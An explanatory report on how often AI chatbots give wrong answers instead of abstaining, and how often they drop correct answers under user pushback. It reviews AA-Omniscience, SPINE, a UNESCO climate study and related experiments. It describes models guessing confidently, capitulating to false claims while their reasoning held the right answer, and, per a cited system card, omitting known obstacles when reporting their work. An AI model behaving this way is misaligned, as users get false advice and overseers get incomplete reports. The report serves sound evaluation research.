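Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy tests reward guessing. If so, models that developers compare on such tests should often guess when they don't know the answer. Benchmarks of factual knowledge measure how often they do. AA-Omniscience is the most useful one here because it records abstentions separately from wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers, had run the current version of the benchmark on 86 models by the time that version launched in October 2026.

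### How a factual benchmark works

Each question is short and has one answer that a grader can check. If the test covered Maria's council, a question might be "On what date does the heating grant close?" The grader would mark "31 March" as correct, "30 April" as incorrect, "some time in March" as partly correct and "I don't know" as not attempted.

AA-Omniscience v1.1 uses these four grades. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each model gets one attempt at each question, without web search or other tools. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the reply against the reference answer. The grader can make mistakes, but matching a date or a name is much easier than judging an essay.

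The test has enough questions to detect large differences between models. If a model answers two thirds of them correctly, its hallucination rate is measured on the remaining 1,000 or so, which gives a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. A difference between 59% and 50% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but one between 51% and 54% could be.

Models might also have seen the questions in training. Artificial Analysis dropped the 600 questions it had published from the original version and now compares each model's results on public and private questions. In October the two sets of scores differed by only 0.2 points on average. This suggests that the public and private questions are equally hard, but it is weak evidence against memorisation because developers had little time to train on the new public set.

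Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, the benchmark has a net score, which is the number of right answers per 100 questions minus the number of wrong ones. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero.

### Why accuracy and the hallucination rate diverge

Accuracy covers all the questions, whereas the hallucination rate covers only those that a model did not get right. Two models that each get 50 of 100 questions right would have the same accuracy, but one with a hallucination rate of 59% would give 29.5 wrong answers and one with a rate of 4% would give 2.

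A low rate does not prove that a model is useful. In September 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. That score would have ranked fifth in November 2025, when only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score, 13, and the highest accuracy, 53%, but it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it did not get right.

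The hallucination rate can rise even when a model gets better. For example, a model that gets 50 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30 has a rate of 40%. If its next version learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it used to abstain, and nothing else changes, it gets 70 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10, and its rate is 67%. Users receive as many wrong answers as before and 20 more correct ones. Someone choosing a chatbot for advice should therefore also look at the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, which can be calculated only by using accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

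### Results from October and November 2026

On the benchmark's current version, Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the rates were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so Astra must have at least matched the 66% accuracy that Opus 5.5 reached at its best setting.

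Several figures in the table below follow from the net scores, which are the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon's net score is 54, and it answers wrongly on 11% of the questions it does not get right, so its accuracy must be about 59%. Argon's net score was outside the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so its accuracy is below 49%.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
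|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum) | 68% | about 69% | about 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 66% or more | 59% | about 20 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | below 49% | 4% | 2 to 3 |

The models that answer the most questions correctly here are also the most likely to guess when they don't know the answer. Opus 5.5 gives about seven more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 13 more wrong ones. Opus would be the better choice for a quiz team, but probably not for a benefits office that had to rely on the model's recall, because a claimant who is told "I don't know" can still ring the council.

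As expected from the birthday example, extra reasoning adds little on this kind of question. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 68% at maximum effort and 67% one setting lower. On the original version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had a slightly better net score at high effort (44) than one setting higher (43).

The benchmark also reports results by field, including law and health. Artificial Analysis colours the chart by comparing models with each other, so a green square for law marks the best model tested, which may still be unreliable on law.

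### How much confidence an answer deserves

A direct test of calibration needs a confidence score for each answer. The standard instructions for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions split evenly between knowledge and reasoning, include a request for this score. However, Artificial Analysis grades models on the test only by the share of answers they get right, so a wrong answer given with 95% confidence counts the same as one given with 20%.

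AA-Omniscience offers a cruder check. Models can abstain, so giving an answer implies that it is good enough to give. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, Carbon got about 93% right, Opus 5.5 about 79% and Fable 5.1 about 76%. On these questions, a user who takes a plain answer to mean "almost certainly" would be nearly justified with Carbon, but Fable 5.1's answer would be wrong about one time in four.

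The experiment by Kalai and colleagues with stated penalties was a stricter test, since it told the models how sure they needed to be. Scores were negative at penalties of three and nine points, which means that fewer than the required 75% and 90% of the answers the models chose to give were right. Either the models overrated their chances or they did not apply the penalty properly, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Either way, an operator who writes "answer only if you are sure" into a system prompt should expect some wrong answers.

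### Developers' own figures

OpenAI's figures for its own models are much lower. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that in September the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later OpenAI changed the rates to 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening it had restored the original figures.

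For the same two models at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) found 51% and 92%. Both sources show a large improvement from one model to the next, but their rates are far apart. The denominator could explain only part of this difference. Artificial Analysis leaves out the questions that a model gets right, but GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on that version of AA-Omniscience was no higher than 65%, so it must have given at least 17 or 18 wrong answers per 100 questions, about four times OpenAI's figure. The questions in OpenAI's test are presumably easier, or closer to what people normally ask.

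Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini consulted, said that the model's system card, the technical document released with it, gives "barely any details about the evaluation". The card omits even the number of test items. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, and it notes in its post that the scores are the best across effort settings. Noise of a few points is tolerable on a score of 60%, but it is most of a 4.2% rate. I think OpenAI's figures are fair evidence that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but poor evidence of how many errors a user will see.

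A high score on another kind of test doesn't show that a model will admit when it does not know something. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Of the AA-Omniscience questions that the same model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about half instead of saying it did not know. A model can work out mathematics from what it already knows, but it can't work out the closing date of a grant that way.

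The system card for GPT-6.2 also describes a fault that tests of short answers would not detect. OpenAI found that its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That finding concerns tasks the models carry out, not questions from the public, but advice can fail in the same way. For example, a chatbot could tell Maria she qualifies without saying anything false about her own savings, but leave out a condition on her partner's savings.

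### Tests that supply the documents

Many products give the model text to read, and other benchmarks match that use more closely. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, has 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of documents. In Artificial Analysis's version, the model receives the full text and must meet every criterion on a checklist to pass. GPT-6 Astra passed on 31% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%.

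These pass rates are not error rates, because each task has about 13 criteria on average and a reply that misses one of them fails. A model that met each criterion 91% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 31% of tasks. Some failures will also be omissions rather than false statements. Between the two OpenAI models, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell by 41 points, while the pass rate on documents rose by only four. Learning to hold back on unknown facts seems to do little to improve the careful reading that a council's own chatbot would need.

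Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, isolates false statements better. It checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to a piece with even one material hallucination, however good the rest is. This is closer to how a client would judge a solicitor's letter.

A small newsroom test gave a similar result to GDP.pdf. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro early in 2026, its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 38 points below that of Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported this drop, but added that in the outlet's own fact-checking test the new model verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro and far fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The outlet described these as initial tests and gave few details, so the exact share deserves little weight. Still, fact-checking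 is part of a newsroom's actual work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was worse at it than its predecessor despite a much better benchmark result.

### Hard questions and unequal harms

AA-Omniscience is designed to be hard. For the current version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that models had largely mastered, because questions that every model gets right don't help to compare them. Someone who asks about the national pension age should therefore get far fewer wrong answers than the 17 or 22 per 100 in the table. The hallucination rate may apply better to ordinary use, as a rough guide to what happens when a question is beyond the model's knowledge, but users seldom know when that has happened. The test is also in English, so it is no guide to the answers Maria would get in another language.

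Switching search off makes the results easier to interpret but less representative of the products people use. A chatbot that retrieves the right page doesn't need to remember the closing date. But it may retrieve last year's page or find no page at all, and if it finds none, it again matters whether it says it does not know. A model also needs some knowledge of its own to search for the right thing and recognize an outdated page.

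More importantly for anyone giving advice, the net score ignores how much harm an error does. It deducts one point for a wrong answer whether the question is about a film's release date or a drug. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever a model has a better than even chance of being right, which is far too low a bar for telling someone whether to claim a benefit. The next table recalculates the scores with heavier penalties, using the approximate figures above.

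| Model | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 comes first and Carbon last. A penalty of one point is enough to put Carbon first, and at nine points both Claude models score lower than a program that never answers. The calculation is a little unfair to them, since nobody told the models about the penalties and they might have abstained more otherwise. But people who ask a chatbot for help don't state a penalty either. Maria lost the whole grant because of a wrong date, when an "I don't know" would only have meant making a phone call.

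### Whether errors have become rarer

On hard questions without search, the best models have become more reliable. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The highest net score rose from 13 that month to 33 by about April 2026 and 44 by September, all on the original version of the test.

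Much of that gain comes from models answering more questions correctly. The most accurate model in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. By September 2026 the most accurate was Fable 5.1, which gave 67 right answers and about 24 wrong ones per 100. Wrong answers fell by two fifths, but the hallucination rate fell much less, from 88% to about 73%. When the leading model didn't answer correctly, it still usually gave a wrong answer instead of saying it did not know.

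How often models abstain has changed unevenly and seems to depend on the developer. In the spring, Artificial Analysis listed a 17% rate of answering wrongly instead of abstaining for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20, but OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%. OpenAI then cut the rate to 51% with GPT-6 Astra while raising accuracy by four points, which shows that a model can become more cautious without losing knowledge. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported a rate of 15% for Argon at its launch, the lowest among leading models.

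Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing results from the two versions of the test. Argon's rate is 4% on the current version, and the new questions may account for much of the difference from 15% on the old one. For the same reason, GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't establish that OpenAI's models have worsened from 51%. The new questions barely changed some models' results (Fable 5.1's net score went from 43 to 46), but finding out whether GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its predecessor would still require testing both on the same questions at the same effort setting.

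## Pushback experiments: how often models abandon correct answers

Pushback experiments include a user who objects, which factual benchmarks leave out. Their results range from models almost never giving way to almost always doing so. Yang and colleagues found that eight models ended up endorsing a wrong answer in only 1.3% of conversations about plain facts. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the argument going for longer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 97 of 100 questions. Both teams tested Claude Sonnet 5 and got very different rates for it, so the choice of models cannot explain the gap.

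### One question, two answers

In the basic experiment, a researcher asks a question with a known answer, records the model's reply, sends an objection such as "Are you sure?" and records the second reply. The model may keep its first answer, change a right answer to a wrong one, or correct a wrong one.

Researchers summarise these outcomes in different ways. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After the objection, it abandons 12 of those 80 answers and corrects 10 of the 20 it had wrong. It has changed 22% of its answers, abandoned 15% of its correct ones (the capitulation rate), and lost two percentage points of accuracy. A reader who mistakes the 22% for the capitulation rate will overestimate how often the model abandons correct answers.

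Some answers would change even if nobody objected. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for one birthday. An experiment that doesn't check how stable the first answer was will count some chance variation as an effect of the user's objection.

### Two early experiments

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the simplest version of the pushback experiment, called FlipFlop, in *Are You Sure?*. They gave ten models seven classification tasks, in which the model chooses a label from a fixed set, and then challenged each answer. On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and accuracy fell by 17%. Accuracy fell by less than the share of changed answers because some changes corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong label with another.

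SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, challenged chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. Its headline figure of 58% counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, though people often cite it as the rate at which chatbots drop correct answers. Only 14.66% of cases went from right to wrong. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model started out wrong, so it is not the chance that a model will abandon a given right answer.

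Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the reported rates don't describe the chatbots people use now. The studies' methods are still useful.

### The UNESCO climate study

On 16 November 2026, UNESCO and University College London released *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya. The researchers tested up to 33 models on climate questions. In a pushback experiment, 15 of these models assessed common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. According to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the user first claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a climate sceptic, which did not affect accuracy. The user then disagreed confidently and offered counter-arguments over several rounds.

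*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that models answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenge. All 15 models eventually confirmed false statements.

News outlets disagree about another of the study's figures, "eight out of ten". TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports it as the share of models that changed their answers. The New Indian Express' *AI models mislead on climate science, reveals UN study* reports it as the share of test cases in which the models failed to answer accurately. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes the sentence from the UNESCO report, which begins "Eight times out of 10, models pivoted at the very first sign" of mild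 disagreement. On its own, this could mean models dropped 80% of their correct answers straight away.

According to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026), about eight in ten of the concessions that models made came at the first objection. This reading of the 80% figure fits the report's other results. If models had instead dropped 80% of their correct answers, a loss of 31 to 35 points would imply that they had started with an accuracy of only about 40%, far below their performance on neutral questions. The figure also can't be the share of models that gave way, because all 15 did.

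If few models later returned to the right answer, a single objection accounted for roughly 25 to 28 of the lost points. In most cases that objection was only "I don't think that's right", like Maria's remark about the closing date.

The later rounds were also harder to resist because the user put forward plausible-sounding fabrications. In a separate test, even the strongest models correctly judged whether new evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim only 71% to 77% of the time. A model that misjudges evidence this often cannot reliably reject false arguments, so some of the reversals may have been failures of judgement rather than attempts to please.

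The researchers also tested five of the models in 13 languages. Accuracy averaged 88.6% in English and was similar in Spanish, French and Portuguese. The models did worse in Swahili (78.3%), Urdu (81.4%), and Hindi and Bengali (83.6%). For nearly half of the questions, the same model gave different answers in different languages.

Those figures measure accuracy, not resistance to objections. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) measured sycophancy in six models and 38 languages, grouped into three tiers by how well resourced they are. All six models were much more sycophantic in the least-resourced tier, and the gap was about the same whether or not the topic was sensitive. Two models, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, were less sycophantic in the less common languages that their training had covered. Someone who writes to a council's chatbot in a language with little online text may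 therefore get an answer that is less accurate and easier to overturn.

### Facts, puzzles and personal choices

Yang and colleagues tested which conditions make a model give in to a user. They put 200 questions in English to eight models from eight developers, with reasoning switched off. In each four-turn conversation, the user asked the question neutrally, then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. Each conversation had 13 versions. In some, the user only repeated the answer, while in others the user also made a fallacious argument or expressed emotion.

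Two other models graded the replies, and the main analysis used only those on which both agreed. Three people labelled a sample of these replies without seeing the grades, and their verdicts matched the models' in 118 of 120 cases. This makes the grading the best-checked of any experiment described here.

The main outcome is adoption, the share of conversations in which the model endorsed the pushed answer at the final turn, excluding those in which it gave that answer from the start. Adoption is broader than capitulation because it includes models that moved from one wrong answer to another, and because some of the questions have no right answer.

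| Type of question | Example | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | The capital of France (the user insists on Lyon) | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle, one clue refutes the user | Which colour belongs to the Swede | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle, many clues needed | Which pet belongs to the Dane | 29.7% |
| Quantity nobody has measured | The exact number of stars in a small galaxy | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Abortion law | 13.1% |
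| Personal choice | A warm bath or a slow walk this evening | 77.0% |

The type of question mattered far more than anything else. The team fitted a statistical model that predicts adoption from the type of question, the chatbot model and the style of pressure, with a measure of fit of 0.523. Removing the type of question cost 0.485 of that, removing the chatbot model cost 0.139, and removing the style of pressure cost 0.009. (The losses overlap, so they add up to more than the total.)

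On questions with a right answer, the team explains the pattern by verification cost, the work it takes to show that the user's answer is wrong. For the puzzles, they could calculate it exactly as the smallest number of clues that together rule the answer out. In one puzzle, a single clue gives the Swede's colour as white, which is enough to rule out a user's answer of red. A model has to combine four clues to show that the Dane does not own the dog in the same puzzle.

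The questions in each pair shared one puzzle and one list of clues, and differed only in what was asked and which answer the user pushed. All eight models adopted the user's answer more often on the harder question, by 7 to 43 percentage points. When it took 12 or 16 clues to refute the user's answer, the adoption rate reached 48.0%. Models that kept their own answer often checked the user's in their reply, for example by quoting the clue it contradicted.

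Questions about benefits can be of either type. Whether Maria qualifies may depend on her savings, her partner's savings and the definition of a household, so refuting a wrong claim about that would mean combining several rules. The closing date is a single fact, but the 1.3% can't be used to predict how reliably a chatbot would stick to it, because the plain facts in the experiment were general knowledge, such as the boiling point of water, not local details.

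To tell whether a model that gave way on a hard puzzle could have solved it, the researchers checked its first answers to the same puzzle in the other 12 versions of the conversation. They counted the puzzle as one the model could solve if at least 80% of those answers were right, and as one it could not solve if at most 20% were. By this measure, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve (11 of 310) and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not (114 of 321). Using several first answers also reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky guess for knowledge.

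Yang and colleagues conclude that most concessions on hard problems are deference to a confident user, but their figures support this less firmly than they claim. The two groups they compare have a combined adoption rate of about 20%, well below the 29.7% for all the hard puzzles, so many concessions must have come from puzzles the comparison leaves out, which a model solved only some of the time. In some of those conversations, the model probably did abandon a right answer.

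Maximum reasoning nearly closed the gap in ability. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 69.9% of the hard puzzles on the first turn without reasoning and 100% with it, and GPT-5.6 Luna went from 24.4% to 98.1%. Neither model adopted a wrong answer it was pushed toward in any of its conversations about puzzles or equations (548 for Sonnet and 648 for Luna). The result covers only two models, and Sonnet's score leaves out some of the largest problems, where it ran out of space before finishing a reply. Still, it is strong evidence that being able to check a claim protects a model against this kind of pressure.

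Reasoning had much less effect on questions with no correct answer to check. Sonnet's endorsement of the user's personal choice fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while Luna's stayed at about 90%. The 77.0% average for personal choices is not an error rate, because preferences such as a bath over a walk can't be wrong. But some of these questions were about how to treat a friend or look after oneself, and people asking for advice on them may want more than agreement. In 303 conversations the model offered crisis resources, such as a helpline, and in 53 of those it also endorsed the choice the user was pushing.

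Models differed most on questions without a checkable answer. Grok 4.3 took the user's side on contested policy in 0.4% of conversations, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 51.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute such gaps to some developers training their models more firmly to stay neutral. A model's record on facts therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond when someone wants approval for a decision.

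### Up to 24 challenges in a row

In SPINE, a second AI model plays a user who is sincere but mistaken and never concedes. Unlike a fixed script, the second model reads each reply and writes a one-sentence challenge to it, which must contain a new argument. The conversation ends when the tested model collapses or after 25 turns. The first turn is the original question, so the tested model faces at most 24 challenges.

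Half of the 200 questions rest on a false assumption. In one, the user believes that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and still firmly maintained this at turn 9, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user.

Tang and colleagues count a reply as collapse only if the model asserts the false claim in its own voice, as a general truth and without conditions. A reply that concedes a point to the user, or stops mentioning the correct explanation, does not count.

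They also count a model as collapsed at the first turn if its opening answer never states the correct position. The last column of the table shows the published figures without these cases, because the model did not give in to pushback.

| Model | Wrong from the start | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns | Right answers abandoned within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 64% |
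| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 97% |

Ignorance therefore explains almost none of the collapse in these four commercial models, but it matters much more for small models. Two chat versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B lacked the correct position on 37 of the 100 questions, so their collapse rates of 88% and 90% are weaker evidence of the effect of pressure.

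The commercial models resisted better on the other 100 questions, which rest on stereotypes about groups of people. Between 0% and 41% collapsed within 5 turns and between 20% and 62% within 25. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models to reject stereotypes but not to defend ordinary facts against a persistent user. In Yang's results on policy questions, resistance also seemed to depend on whether training had covered the case.

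The strict definition of collapse misses some bad advice. One model told a traveller not to believe that everyone in a country was a thief but to act as if they were. The reply did not count as a collapse because the model had not endorsed the stereotype, but a traveller who followed the advice would behave as if it had. Similarly, a chatbot answering a benefits enquiry could help the user plan for a wrong deadline without ever confirming it.

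The grading is the weakest part of the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and judged every reply, and it was also one of the models tested, so its own results may be biased. A human who labelled 100 turns without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 88. Occasional mistakes matter more here than in a short test because a single verdict of collapse ends the conversation. If the judge wrongly saw a collapse in 1% of turns, a model that never gave way would still have about a one in five chance of being marked as collapsing within 24 challenges. The false alarm rate on the stereotype questions cannot have been much higher than 1%, because GPT-5.6 Terra was judged to have kept its answer on 80 of the 100. False alarms could explain part of the long-run collapse rates, but they could not alone produce rates above 60%.

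Four of the tested models expose their reasoning, so the researchers could check what a model had written just before it gave in. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning called agreeing with the user a lie and included a plan to add a correcting note, but the reply left the note out. On the questions with a false assumption, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of collapses for DeepSeek and Gemini, 65% for the reasoning version of Olmo and 50% for Claude Sonnet 5.

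This is evidence that these models often had the right answer when they gave the wrong one. Studies of models' internal layers also suggest this. It is weaker evidence of why they gave the wrong one, because written reasoning does not always reflect what produced a reply. Another AI model, Claude Fable 5, also did the sorting. Whatever the cause, a user who saw only DeepSeek's reply would have had no sign that the model's written reasoning contradicted it.

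### Why the rates differ so much

The three recent experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Yang and colleagues | UNESCO and University College London | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a right answer | General knowledge, clinical facts, puzzles, equations | Common climate misconceptions | Questions with a false assumption |
| Challenges | 3 | Several rounds | Up to 24 |
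| User | Fixed script | Objections and counter-arguments | AI model that adapts to each reply |
| Measure | Pushed answer endorsed at the last turn | Fall in accuracy | Any collapse ends the conversation |
| Result | 1.3% on plain facts, 29.7% on hard puzzles | 31 to 35 points | 65% to 97% |

The number of challenges is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference between the two experiments on its own. In SPINE, Claude Sonnet 5 had abandoned about 40% of its right answers by turn 5, after four challenges. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, its adoption rate on common facts was below 4% after three challenges.

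Part of the difference comes from the adaptive simulated user. When Tang and colleagues reran their false-assumption questions on DeepSeek V4 Pro with a fixed script of four follow-ups instead, its collapse rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. Using a weaker model as the simulated user, or giving it fewer kinds of argument, also lowered the rate, but by less.

The remaining 20% is still far above 1.3%. Initial ignorance probably explains some of the gap, since DeepSeek's first answers were wrong on 8% of the questions in the main run. The choice of questions probably explains much of the rest. An explanation of how a traffic sensor works gives a persistent user more points to dispute than a one-word answer like "Paris". The climate misconceptions are probably closer to the traffic sensor question. People argue about them in public, so a model's training data contains the false version many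 times as well as the true one.

Studies also disagree about when models give in, and the use of an adaptive user explains why. Yang and colleagues found that 84.0% of the concessions present at the last turn had first appeared after the first push, close to the eight in ten in the climate study. They conclude that a model which withstands the first challenge usually withstands the conversation. In SPINE, however, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25 questions in the first five turns and on another 40 in the next twenty. A scripted user who repeats the same answer gives the model nothing new to respond to, but SPINE's user makes a new argument every time. Someone who keeps finding new reasons may therefore succeed long after the first push, when simple insistence would usually fail.

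A modest risk of abandoning a right answer also adds up over a long conversation. Terra abandoned 64% of its right answers over 24 challenges, or an average of about 4% per challenge. The 4% is more relevant to a user who objects once, and the 64% to one who keeps objecting.

Scoring adds to the effect because SPINE stops at the first collapse, so a model has no chance to recover. Yang and colleagues scored the last turn, by which time some models had withdrawn a concession. When they counted a concession at any turn, average adoption across all their questions rose only from 13.2% to 16.5%, so the scoring rule makes little difference over three challenges, though it could make much more over 24.

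The experiments differ on whether reasoning helps. Maximum reasoning eliminated concessions on puzzles, but SPINE's models often collapsed even when they had just reasoned their way to the correct position. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B collapsed about as often as the ordinary chat version on the false assumptions (88% against 90%) and more often on the stereotypes (62% against 44%). The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the correct answer but does not ensure that the model will state it. Running SPINE's questions on the same commercial model with reasoning off and at maximum would test this directly, but nobody has yet done so.

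The two studies reached opposite conclusions about emotional appeals. In SPINE, the model's position weakened on 44.3% of the turns in which the user appealed to emotion, about twice the rate for direct disagreement (21.6%) or flawed logic (20.0%). Yang and colleagues found that adding emotion to the user's message lowered adoption by about three points compared with plain repetition.

SPINE counted any weakening, however slight, while Yang and colleagues counted only endorsement at the end. More importantly, SPINE's simulated user chose when to appeal to emotion, and may have done so when the model was already wavering. Yang and colleagues compared conversations that were identical except for an added sentence, so their study is better evidence about cause. But that sentence was scripted, and an emotional message that responds to what the model has just said could work differently. Ibrahim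 and colleagues found that sadness widened the accuracy gap for models trained to be warm, which is another reason not to dismiss the effect.

None of these experiments matches Maria's case, in which a user objected once, without evidence, to an obscure local fact. Models would probably abandon a correct answer more often in that case than they do with well-known facts, and certainly less often than they do after 24 arguments. The closest comparisons are the climate study and Lee's experiment. In the climate study, models seem to have lost about a quarter of their accuracy after the first objection. In Lee's experiment, one expression of doubt led small models to abandon 11% to 13% of the answers they had been most confident in. These results suggest that a chatbot would keep the right date most of the time, but not reliably enough for someone with a grant at stake.

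### When the chatbot knows the user

All of these experiments began with a new conversation, but many chatbots now remember earlier ones. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and gave models this history before asking for a response. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports that most models became more agreeable, with the largest increases coming from a short profile of the user, like those stored by a chatbot's memory feature. Models also moved closer to the user's own viewpoint, but only when they could infer it accurately from the history.

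The study suggests that tests that start from a blank conversation may understate how readily a chatbot agrees with someone who uses it every day. But it covered few people, and it measured agreement and the mirroring of opinions, so it does not show that chatbots abandon correct answers more often for users they remember.

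## When changing an answer is an improvement

Most pushback experiments count only the right answers that a model abandons, not the wrong answers it corrects. A program that never changed an answer would get a perfect score, even though it would have kept wrongly telling Maria that only people out of work can claim. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval's headline figure is also flawed, because it counts valid corrections as sycophancy.

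Stubbornness is also hard to define. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer when a supplied document supports a different one. The documents in that test are deliberately false, so a model can count as stubborn for keeping a true answer. The rule suits a council's own chatbot, where the current leaflet should override what the model learned in training, but it is much less suitable for a chatbot that reads whatever users paste in.

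The two faults may also be hard to separate inside a model. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small open models to zero, choosing them only because they supported giving way to users. The models then gave way less often and their general ability barely changed, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

### Short and long replies to the same objection

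Lee looked inside four small open models for signs that they were giving in to pushback, and also counted how often they corrected wrong answers. Each model first chose one of four options without writing out any reasoning. The user then objected without giving a reason, and the model wrote a reply before choosing again. Lee limited the reply to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) in most of the short runs and to 1,024 in the long ones.

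The limit on reply length determined whether Qwen3-4B lost or gained accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. With short replies, the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. With long replies, it corrected 43.2%, abandoned 13.6% and gained 5.7 points. The larger Qwen3-8B lost 2.6 points with short replies and gained 3.8 with long ones.

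A correction rate of 43.2% is better than chance. A model that replaced every wrong answer with a random pick from the other three options would correct only a third of them.

However, the objection may not have caused the improvement. The models gave their first answers without writing out any reasoning, and their second after writing up to several hundred words of it. Lee did not test a neutral request to think again, so the chance to reason could account for the whole gain. A chatbot that reasons before its first answer has probably already corrected many of these errors.

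### The break-even accuracy

Whether an objection raises accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the correction rate and k the capitulation rate. The model gains (1 − a)c by repairing wrong answers and loses ak by abandoning right ones, so the net change is

(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is below c/(c + k), which Lee calls the break-even accuracy.

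For Qwen3-4B with long replies, gains and losses from changing answers would cancel out at a first-answer accuracy of 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. The model's first answers were 66% accurate, so out of 1,000 questions it started with 660 right and 340 wrong. It corrected 147 of the wrong answers and changed 90 of the right ones to wrong, a net gain of 57 correct answers, or 5.7 percentage points.

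Suppose a model with the same two rates started at 90% accuracy because the questions were easy. Out of 1,000 questions, it would correct 43 of its 100 wrong answers but change 122 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy would fall by 7.9 points. The same tendency to reconsider would help on a hard exam, where more of the initial answers are wrong.

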